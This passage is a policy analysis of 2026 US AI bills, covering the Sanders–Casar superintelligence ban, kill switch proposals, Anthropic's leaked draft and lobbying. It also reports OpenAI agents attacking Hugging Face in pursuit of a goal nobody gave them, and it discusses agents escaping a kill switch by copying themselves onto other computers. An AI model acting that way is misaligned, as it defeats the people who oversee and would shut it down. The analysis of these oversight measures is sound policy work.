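The pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. MeriTalk wrote that the pause would last until Congress established the rules, but according to the sponsors' summary, the department would set them. The executive branch could therefore end the pause without another vote in Congress, whereas under Sanders's data center moratorium, 41 senators could prevent construction from resuming.

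This gives the president a lot of influence over how long the pause lasts. A president who disliked the pause could quickly staff the department with people who agreed and have them issue weak rules. One who wanted a longer pause could leave jobs empty, since hardly any federal department is ever literally fully staffed. A minimum standard for the rules and a definite test of readiness would limit both kinds of abuse.

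Even a president acting in good faith would need time to set up a Department of AI. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of the November 2002 law that created it, but it did so by absorbing 22 existing agencies. A Department of AI would have little to absorb besides the small testing center at the Commerce Department. It would have to hire specialists, propose rules, take public comments and defend the results in court. Two years would be a fairly optimistic estimate for this work.

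### The Department of Artificial Intelligence

The department would have cabinet rank, and an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts would give it independent scientific and technical advice. After the pause, a developer of advanced AI would go through roughly these steps:

1. It obtains a charter from the department, which any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need.
2. It submits a plan to the department before it starts developing a model.
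3. The department monitors the model for dangerous capabilities at every stage of its life, and supervises the removal of any that it finds.
4. The developer gets the department's final approval before releasing the model to the public.

This is licensing of both the company and the model, a choice that the 2023 framework left open.

The early plan is the most useful addition, since few earlier proposals would have given officials advance notice of a training run. But a developer can only roughly predict a model's abilities before training it, so the department might in good faith approve a plan for a model that turned out to be a superintelligence. The developer would discover this from its own tests.

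Developers' incentives to test their models and report the results depend on the mental state that the crime requires. If it is a crime to build a superintelligence by accident, a developer with alarming test results has a strong reason to hide them or stop testing. If it is a crime only to build one knowingly, developers would benefit from not testing too thoroughly. A good solution would be to protect a company from prosecution if it stops the model and reports it within a day or two, then hands it over for supervised destruction.

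Final approval applies to public deployment, so limits on a company's internal use of its own models would depend on the department's monitoring and whatever rules it set. Those limits could still be much stricter than S. 2938.

### Prison and dissolution

Individuals who violated the ban or the pause, or tried to get around them, could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum in S. 5616 and the FRONTIER Act. Sanders and Casar compare this penalty to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

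The threat of dissolution would frighten a company that does nothing but AI, but it is less believable against Google, because dissolving Google would also end its search engine, email and maps. American prosecutors have been wary of destroying large companies since 2002, when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its indictment over the Enron scandal and thousands of innocent employees lost their jobs. A judge or prosecutor who thought the punishment too harsh might let a guilty company off altogether. The summary lists no fines, though a large daily fine would be easier to use than dissolution, especially for a late plan or a missing document.

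Dissolving a company also leaves open what happens to its models. Normally a dissolved company's assets go to its creditors, who would want to sell the weights of a valuable model to the highest bidder. The department could supervise the destruction of a banned superintelligence, but Congress would have to say who gets the company's other models.

### Pausing without China

The sponsors want other countries to adopt the same ban. The AI Department would have to work with the State Department on international agreements, and the summary also lists coordination with allies and export controls as ways to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. The American ban and pause would take effect even if none of these measures were in place, so the most common objection to the bill is that China would carry on while American companies stopped.

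President Trump had argued for racing the day before the text came out, telling the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Roll Call reported that he also repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, in the same week as Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for slower development. According to Newsweek, he would be open to a verifiable pause if it were "truly global" and included China, but thinks this unlikely. He prefers to slow development in democracies while also slowing China by controlling chip exports, tightening security at AI laboratories and cracking down on distillation.

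The strength of the objection depends on how long the pause lasts and how fast China moves in the meantime. If American developers lead by *L* months and stop completely, and Chinese developers progress at a fraction *r* of the speed at which the Americans had been moving, the lead is gone after

L / r

months. With a nine-month lead and Chinese developers moving at full speed, it would last nine months. If export controls and better security cut their speed in half, it would last a year and a half. To keep any lead through a two-year pause, the United States would have to hold China to less than three-eighths of full speed.

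This calculation exaggerates the problem in one respect, because American developers could go on improving smaller models and their algorithms. It also leaves out the risk that American businesses might switch to Chinese models if the pause did not restrict new foreign ones. American companies could not train new models above 10^25 operations during the pause, but Chinese developers could, and they release many of their models for anyone to download.

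Casar acknowledged that people in the tech industry and elsewhere object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He replied that voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't answer the concern about competition from China. That concern is stronger for binding rules than for voluntary ones, because a company can abandon a promise once a Chinese rival overtakes it but would have to obey a statute until Congress or the department acted.

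He gave a better reply in an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, proposing that the United States seek international agreements as it did during the Cold War. That history is partly encouraging. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all suspended nuclear tests in late 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, but in 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. But those rivals had stopped at about the same time, and a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is far easier to detect than a training run in an ordinary-looking building.

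The bill's sponsors plainly believe that nobody could control a superintelligence, while Trump believes that whoever builds it first could. If the sponsors are right, an American victory in the race would be as disastrous as a Chinese one, and a US halt would at least remove the most likely builder, and perhaps most of the pressure on China to hurry. If Trump is right, an authoritarian government might gain an overwhelming military advantage if the US stopped alone. People who are unsure have good reason to prefer a negotiated halt, and Sanders has urged Trump to work with Xi on a ban. Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for a more modest agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

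The permanent ban is easier to defend than the pause on this point, because the pause would set the United States back in the race immediately, while the ban would not do so until an American company was about to build a superintelligence. That delay leaves at least some time to negotiate.

### Supporters and critics

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill in statements shared with the Associated Press. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for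 humanity". These employees see the technology up close, and endorsing the bill took some courage because their employers would lose a great deal under it. Their statements don't show what most AI researchers think, however, because they come from a few people who volunteered their views.

Sanders's Senate office also complained that the companies had taken no meaningful steps to back up their own promises to stop development. OpenAI had said it would "halt further development", and Meta that it would "stop development", if their technology became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. But these promises applied only under certain conditions, while the bill would stop all the companies at once, whether or not their models met those conditions.

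Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who had criticized the FRONTIER Act draft for displacing state laws, thought this bill went too far in the other direction. He told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that "a more measured approach is necessary". This is a bad sign for the bill, because his group shares the sponsors' fear of losing control of AI and would be a natural ally.

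Another objection is that the bill would sacrifice the benefits of better AI, above all in medicine. Casar said that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". He has a good case for specialized tools. ESM3, a large model from 2024 that designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. Researchers could also keep using existing general models, so the pause would mainly delay benefits that depend on stronger ones. The ban, by contrast, would give up any cure that only a superintelligence could find, for as long as the ban lasted. Someone who agrees with Scholz about the chance of catastrophe would easily accept that loss, but someone who puts the chance at one in a million would not.

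Axios noted a different criticism, that talk of an AI apocalypse advertises the industry and distracts from harms on a human scale. Sanders has tried to address both kinds of harm. In June he introduced a bill to create a sovereign wealth fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, according to Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

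### Prospects

The bill had no number when Sanders and Casar, its only known sponsors, unveiled it, and no committee appears to have taken it up since. Cappelletti judged that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that could not agree on much weaker rules. Like the other bills, it will lapse in January.

Sanders has some unusual allies. In September he attended an AI conference alongside Republicans including former White House adviser Steve Bannon. After the midterms he declared a national emergency over AI and again urged Congress to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. A Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek found that 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but this is poor evidence of support for a ban because nearly every proposal in Congress offers some kind of guardrail.

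The new Democratic majority will make a hearing more likely. Passing the bill would still take 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who wants to win the race to superintelligence. The ban might have a better chance of passing as a separate bill, because members who believe that superintelligence is many years away could vote for it with little effect on the companies in their states, whereas the pause and the new department would affect those companies immediately.

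### Slotkin's call for a pause

On 7 December 2026, Elissa Slotkin, a relatively moderate Democratic senator from Michigan, called in an interview for an immediate halt to the development of advanced models and the construction of data centers (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing," she said. Her plan also includes an oversight agency and an "AI Bill of Rights" (McNamara, 2026, *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects*).

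Slotkin announced a plan but does not appear to have filed a bill. To write one, she would have to settle the most important questions about a pause, namely which models it covers and what ends it. She also proposed a joint congressional committee modeled on the one for atomic energy. She told Time that the country had experience of taking a dangerous new technology and "putting left and right limits around it".

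Her limits on chip sales address the objection about China more directly than the hope of future treaties does. In the calculation above, they would lower *r*, the speed of Chinese progress. They are also far narrower than the export ban in Sanders's data center bill. The effect would be gradual, because Chinese developers would keep the chips they already have.

Nuala O'Connor, an AI governance expert and former Walmart executive, told Newsweek that it was uncertain whether any legal mechanism existed for a federally mandated, industry-wide pause. She expected more targeted restraints, such as product liability and tighter export controls. Her doubt applies mainly to a pause ordered by a president under existing law. Congress has broad power to regulate interstate commerce and could create the mechanism by statute.

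### The Lieu–Moran kill switch bill

The bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran is a much smaller step, because developers could keep building more powerful models as long as they could switch them off. Republicans should find it easier to support, since it costs companies little until something goes wrong. Moran is a Republican, as is John Kennedy of Louisiana, who questioned Altman in 2023 and planned a kill switch bill in the Senate.

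For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, a kill switch mostly requires good engineering. The developer needs to be able to stop every copy at once and to keep the controls where the model cannot reach them. The switch is much less useful once a model has escaped, because agents that have copied themselves onto other people's computers will keep running after the developer shuts down its servers. It also cannot stop downloaded copies of an open-weight model. If the bill required a working switch for every powerful model, it could effectively ban the open release of such models, and Congress should debate that consequence directly.

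The July breach illustrates why a shutdown power needs a duty to monitor and report alongside it. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to Sanders's Senate office, and the Department of Homeland Security could hardly have ordered a shutdown before then. In December, kill switch bills were still in committee.

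## What AI companies have asked of Congress

In 2025 most large AI companies wanted Congress to pass a law to stop the states from regulating AI. By late 2026 the heads of several leading developers were saying that AI was advancing too fast, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to block training runs, including Anthropic's. No other large developer is known to have asked for as much.

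### The campaign against state laws

In March 2025 the White House collected comments on a planned AI strategy. OpenAI, whose chief executive had endorsed licensing two years earlier, proposed that developers who voluntarily gave the federal government access to their models get relief from state AI laws in return. Google also asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models, and argued that developers often cannot see or control what their customers do with a model.

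Some companies were willing to accept preemption without federal rules. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. INCOMPAS, a trade association whose members include large technology companies, publicly defended the idea. This contrasted with Microsoft's position in 2023, when its president called licensing "indispensable" in some high-risk cases. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the moratorium in a newspaper article, and the Senate voted it down 99 to 1.

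Venture investors also wanted preemption, but for a different reason. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many AI startups, argued that Congress should punish harmful uses of AI and leave model development alone, because a small company cannot afford to follow 50 states' rules. This principle would rule out almost every bill on frontier models, since testing, licensing and emergency orders all apply to a model before anyone has misused it.

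### The employees' letter and Amodei's September essay

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They wanted the means to slow down, such as ways to check that other companies and countries are slowing down too, but did not ask for an immediate pause.

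Amodei adopted the phrase six weeks later. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for changing course. AI's growing ability to build better AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and the OpenAI agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal that nobody gave them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

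The essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to bring in authoritarian countries. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal. Their support did not require any of them to accept a particular law.

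### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei turned the idea into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes most of the details:

1. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. It must also disclose serious incidents, with the sensitive details going only to evaluators or regulators.
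2. Government agencies, or private organizations that they license, test every frontier model for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators get "roughly employee-like access" to each company, to check its safety practices.
4. A "speed limit" prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement. A much more capable model might have to wait 60 to 90 days before it helps to build the next one.
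5. The law limits how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

For the fifth principle, Amodei had considered a cap on the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds based on what models can do, and an agency would block any model that crosses a threshold without good enough safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, points out that thresholds reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap would only slow it down. Thresholds would also be better for Nvidia, because a cap would directly reduce its sales.

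Parekh describes the second and fifth principles together as close to a license to train. The outline doesn't say whether a company must wait for the agency to approve its safeguards before training. If it must, the rule is in effect a licensing requirement; otherwise it is only a veto. In either case, the government's power would be much broader than under the FRONTIER Act, which lets officials stop a model only if a catastrophic risk is imminent.

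The outline also leaves open who would do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a security think tank, considered this question in a June review of a different framework. That framework would require developers to submit models to the Commerce Department's testing center, but the center could not block a release, and developers could proceed if the center missed a deadline. The institute concluded that such a rule would be only as effective as the center's staffing allowed. It also noted that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry, since there are only about five frontier companies to assess.

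The waiting period is the most original of the five ideas. If a model has to wait *w* days before helping to build its successor, the number of generations that can build on one another in a year is at most

365 / w

which is six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. Developers now bring out major models every few months, so the rule would cost them fairly little at first. It would matter more if AI-run research shortened the cycle to weeks, which is when people would have the least time to notice that something was wrong. The weak point is that the wait applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could divide one large advance into several small ones and never have to wait, unless the law measured progress from the last model that had completed its wait.

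Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days, which would allow 26 generations a year. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the time would go mainly into protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay.

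Amodei still rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants chip export controls, a crackdown on distillation, and a block on China's remote use of data centers. He does not make preemption of state laws a condition. He wants a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he adds that complying with the law should not shield a company from lawsuits.

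### The bill Anthropic circulated privately

Six weeks before that outline appeared, the public got an unusual chance to compare a company's statements with its lobbying. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) relayed an account from three people with knowledge of the effort, and Politico published the draft. Anthropic had already set out what it wanted in a June framework, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, so there are three versions of its position from the same half-year:

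| | June framework | Draft bill, leaked in October | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the developer | At least one qualified independent evaluator | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies or licensed evaluators |
| Who can stop a model | The government, with safeguards against misuse of the power | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The government, through a defined administrative process |
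| What it can stop | Deployment | A model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards | Release, training and internal use |
| State laws on frontier safety | Congress may displace them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Displaced | Remain, and may go further in most areas |

The draft was the weakest of the three. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) also found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, so Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. To stop a model, the department would have to argue its case in court from scratch, and the judge would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer,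 its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who was "viscerally angry" about the draft, noted that it did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

The draft would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably have made a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Hashim did find some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including good security rules and provisions on AI that escapes containment or automates AI research.

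Criticism of the level of harm at which the power applied was less convincing. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) led with the threshold, which is $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic had copied these figures from California law, and the FRONTIER Act uses them too. The two proposals differ mainly in procedure. The FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary stop a model first and defend the decision later, while Anthropic's draft would let the model keep running until a court ruled.

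Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics over the following weekend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying that a few congressional offices had asked to see the June framework as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Cimino defended the court's role as a guard against abuse, comparing it to how officials handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that in those cases a court can issue a temporary order without first hearing from the employer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would change the text.

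Anthropic had a reason to be wary of giving officials a quick veto, because earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labeled it a supply chain risk after it refused to drop limits on the military's use of its models. But protecting a company from a vindictive administration doesn't require letting auditors certify themselves, and this part of the draft is hard to explain except as a concession to the industry or to the Republicans whose votes it would need. The November outline dropped most of what the critics disliked, but nobody outside Congress and the company knows whether Anthropic's lobbyists are now circulating a bill that matches it.

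### The other companies

On the day Amodei's outline came out, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for companies to share limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to raise those limits only as they proved their safeguards. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. Parekh noticed that the essay gives the government no role and proposes no waiting period or enforcement. The limits would therefore work only if every participating company kept to them.

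Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters at the Capitol in December 2025 that separate state rules would halt the industry and that a single federal standard would be wiser. Nvidia also opposes hardware kill switches in its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Huang and Amodei have disagreed all year about exports to China, where Nvidia wants to sell. Amodei supports three bills to restrict sales or track chips: the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.

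Musk signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause and supported a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing. But his company xAI has since challenged AI laws in California and Colorado.

| Company | Outside testing | Licensing or a power to block | Pause or slowdown | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants it to be mandatory | Wants a power to block training and release | Slower progress, but no general pause | Only in exchange for a strong federal law, and then narrow |
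| OpenAI | Offered voluntary testing in 2025 | Altman opposed prior approval in 2025 | Shared limits, with no named enforcer | Asked for it in 2025 |
| Google | Signed the accord, which includes outside audits | No known support | Hassabis backs a slowdown | Asked for it in 2025 |
| Meta | Signed the accord | No known support | No known support | Its lobbyists sought it in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Did not sign the accord in September | Supported licensing in 2023, but urged a light touch in 2025 | No known support | Its lobbyists sought it in 2025 |
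| Nvidia | Signed the accord | Its chief scientist opposed licensing models in 2023 | No known support | Wants a single federal standard |
| xAI | Signed the accord | No known support | Musk welcomed Amodei's September plan | Fights state laws in court |

The accord in the table is the voluntary White House agreement of September 2026, which does not legally require the companies that signed it to let the government test their models.

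### Lobbying and election money

Federal law requires companies that lobby Congress to file quarterly reports of what they spend on lobbying. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each, up from $1.76 million for OpenAI and $720,000 for Anthropic in 2024. These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, which for Meta includes privacy and children's safety.

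Lobbying filings list the bills and subjects that a company's lobbyists discussed, but not which side they took, so a company that tried to strengthen a testing requirement and one that tried to defeat it could file identical reports. The leaked Anthropic draft is therefore better evidence of what a company asked for than years of disclosures. It also makes Anthropic look worse than its rivals in one respect, perhaps unfairly, because none of their drafts have leaked.

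Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It wants a single national policy on AI and opposes candidates who favor strict state rules. Its main donors included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money rather than the company's. An affiliated group, Build American AI, ran a $10 million advertising campaign for a national framework. Meta set up separate committees for state races and planned to spend $65 million through them.

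In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards and hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million in all. One of the group's leaders is Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. His praise for the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and criticism of preemption therefore come from someone whose political group is partly funded by an AI developer, though he held these views before the donation. His position on preemption is also stricter than the one in Anthropic's own draft.

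The two networks supported both Democrats and Republicans, so the Democratic victory in November does not show whose money worked better. Individual races are not much clearer, because committees like to back candidates who are already likely to win, which improves their record without changing any result. Their advertisements also often avoid AI, because other subjects move more voters. The money may have had more effect on members of Congress who never faced an attack but saw what happened to others.

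### The charge of regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, typically to keep out competitors, a pattern known as regulatory capture. David Sacks, a venture investor who advises Trump on technology, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and repeated the charge against Amodei's November outline. Thomas Massie of Kentucky, a libertarian-leaning Republican who often defies Trump, has also called the industry's requests regulatory capture. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asked who would benefit most from the rules, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

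Sacks's most specific complaint was about the compute threshold in the leaked draft. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that a threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He would have a strong case if compute were the only test, since a developer can rent that much computing for about $14 million. But Anthropic's June framework covers only companies that also earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, so hardly any startup would qualify.

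Anthropic's financial test would also cover well-funded laboratories with no revenue, because high spending alone is enough to meet it. The FRONTIER Act does not cover these laboratories.

Costs would still fall unevenly on the companies above the threshold. Suppose evaluators, reports and security cost each company $20 million a year. That is 4 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.04 percent for one that earns $50 billion. A law could reduce the larger company's advantage by having the government pay for the tests or by adding duties gradually as a company grows.

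Several of Amodei's requests would help Anthropic more directly:

- A crackdown on distillation would protect its models from cheaper imitations, including American ones if the rules were broad. There is a safety argument for it as well, because the imitation may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.
- A power to block releases would be hardest on developers of open-weight models, which nobody can recall. Anthropic keeps the weights of its main models to itself.
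- Limits on the rate of progress could preserve the existing ranking of companies. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down.
- The September plan has rival companies agree on limits to progress, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, since customers usually lose from it. Congress could permit such agreements, but it would need to make sure that they covered safety and not prices or market shares.

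Other provisions would mostly burden the leading companies, since small companies would not have to accept evaluators in their offices or let officials stop a training run. The effect of the waiting period depends on how Congress defines a significantly more capable model. If the definition is a model well ahead of everything on the market, only the leader has to wait, and its rivals can catch up. If it is a model well ahead of the same company's previous one, every company has to wait and the leader keeps its lead. A senator could test Anthropic's motives by proposing the first definition and seeing whether the company still supported the bill.

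In a passage that Stanton quotes, Amodei answers the charge by saying that no one should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves as a complete solution. Even if most of them behaved safely, a single company that didn't could endanger the public. This explains why a sincere company would ask for a law, but an insincere one could say the same thing. In a companion article, Parekh (2026) noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. Investors did not think the outline would hurt the company, though they may have thought that Congress was unlikely to pass it.

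Regulatory capture can mean weakening a regulator as well as using it against competitors. Sacks's criticism was of the second kind, but the October draft is more open to the first. It would have let evaluators certify themselves, left the department unable to tighten the standards, and banned stronger state rules. These terms would have suited every large developer, including those that opposed Anthropic on almost everything else.

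## One model put through every bill

Suppose a large developer finishes training a general-purpose model on day 0, after 3 × 10^26 operations, and wants to sell access to it from day 60. The model will run on the company's own servers. Suppose also Congress passed one of these bills a few years earlier, so officials have had time to write its rules and license any auditors. The company is in the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

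| Bill | Covers the model? | What is due, and when | Who could stop the release, and on what showing | Cost of 90 days of defiance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Hawley–Blumenthal) | Yes | Participation from the start of training, and materials on request | Nobody, if the developer has participated | At least $90 million |
| S. 5061 (Warner, July) | Yes, if it performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk | Registration, and weights to the NSA, by day 39 | Nobody | At least $9 million |
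| Warner's September bill | Probably | Government access by day 15 | Unclear | Unknown |
| H.R. 9925 (FRONTIER Act) | Yes | Model card by day 60 | The commerce secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $900 million for breaching an emergency order, and up to ten years in prison if willful |
| S. 4214 (data center moratorium) | No | Nothing | Nobody | None |
| Superintelligence bill (Sanders–Casar) | Yes | Charter and plan before training, approval by day 60 | The Department of AI, by withholding approval | Up to 20 years in prison, and dissolution of the company |
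| S. 5616 (Romney group, lapsed) | Yes | Evaluation and notice by day 60 | An under secretary of commerce, on finding an insufficiently mitigated weapons or cyber risk | Up to $90 million for skipping the evaluation; up to ten years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model |

The row for the superintelligence bill assumes that the bill's pause has ended and that the model is not a superintelligence. If the pause were still in effect, the company could not legally have trained the model, because training used 30 times the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations. The table omits the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft because its negotiators have not published any text.

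Only Warner's bills guarantee officials a fixed period with the finished model. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could ask for the weights on day 1, on day 59 or never. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require any official to see the model before customers do. A licensed auditor reports on the company's safeguards at least every six months, but if the last report came 30 days before the model was finished, the next might not arrive until about day 150. The under secretary could order an extra assessment sooner.

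The Romney group's bill could have disrupted the company's schedule even if the review found no problem. If the company filed its notice on day 10, a full review could run until day 100. The company could legally release the model on day 60, but it might have to withdraw it 40 days later. The superintelligence bill is harder to plan around because its sponsors' summary gives no deadline for the department's decision.

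S. 4214 would let the release go ahead on day 60. But if the model became popular, the company could not build or upgrade a data center to serve the new customers.

### What 90 days of defiance would cost

If the company breaks the law from day 60 to day 150, it would owe at least $1 million a day under S. 2938, or at least $90 million in total. The fine could start earlier because the duty to participate begins with the training run. A developer that had refused to participate since the start of a 100-day run would owe at least $250 million by day 150.

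For the FRONTIER Act the calculation is

90 days × $10 million = $900 million

but the government would need two orders to get there. If the commerce secretary served a provisional order on day 60, it would lapse by day 105. The secretary would have to issue a final order before then, which would last another 90 days. If the provisional order lapsed first, the maximum fine would be $450 million, and the secretary could not issue another on the same facts. The company could shorten the government's time by asking for a hearing on the day it received the order. The secretary would have to decide by day 90, and the provisional order would lapse a week later.

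The maximum for failing to publish a model card is much lower, at $1 million a day or $90 million over the period.

How much these sums matter depends on the company:

- A developer that only just qualifies for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, takes in about $410 million in 90 days. The minimum fine under S. 2938 would be 22 percent of that. The maximum under the FRONTIER Act would be more than twice the company's revenue for the period.
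- OpenAI had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, according to press reports, or $3.2 billion in 90 days. The two fines would be about 3 percent and 28 percent of that, and less now that the company is larger.
- Alphabet, which owns Google, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025. The two fines would be about 0.1 percent and 0.9 percent of its revenue for 90 days.

A company that cared only about money would ignore a daily fine smaller than the model's daily profit. If the fine were $10 million a day, the model would have to make more than $3.65 billion a year in profit. Some models may already make that much, and more will. The $9 million minimum under S. 5061 would be a small expense for any company in this list.

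Besides imposing fines, the FRONTIER Act would let the attorney general ask a federal court to enforce an emergency order. Under the House text, the court "shall" issue an injunction once the government shows a violation. The government would not have to prove irreparable harm, which is normally required. Executives who ignored the injunction would be in contempt of court, and anyone who willfully directed the violation could go to prison. S. 2938 has no such provision, so a very rich company could treat its fine as a cost of doing business unless a judge set it far above the minimum.

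### Who has to prove what

Suppose that on day 50, government testers report that the model would probably give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and the company's testers disagree.

Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would give the company its report, but the company could still release the model on day 60. S. 5061 would have much the same result. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the NSA's director would share guidance to "inform voluntary vendor actions", and calls the arrangement a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime.

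The commerce secretary could stop the release under the FRONTIER Act, but only by finding that the risk was imminent. That requirement would be hard to meet if a court gave "imminent" its ordinary meaning, because making a biological weapon could take months even with good advice. The secretary would need relatively little proof, however. The bill requires "adequate evidence" at a hearing without defining the phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is less than a plaintiff needs to win an ordinary civil suit. Ten days would be enough time to act, because the secretary can issue a provisional order without a technical assessment.

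S. 5616 set a lower threshold for blocking a release. The under secretary could prohibit the release because the company had not done enough to reduce the risk, even if no one was about to make a weapon. The superintelligence bill goes further by requiring the department's approval. If officials could not decide which testers were right, they could withhold approval until the company persuaded them. A disagreement between competent testers would therefore normally lead to a release under the FRONTIER Act but a delay under the superintelligence bill.

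I would be wrong to treat either result as a flaw in drafting: the sponsors disagree about which mistake is worse.

### The same abilities with less compute

Better algorithms might let a rival build an equally capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations. On the earlier assumption of a halving every year, this would not take long. The compute falls below 10^26 when

3 × 10^26 / 2^t < 10^26

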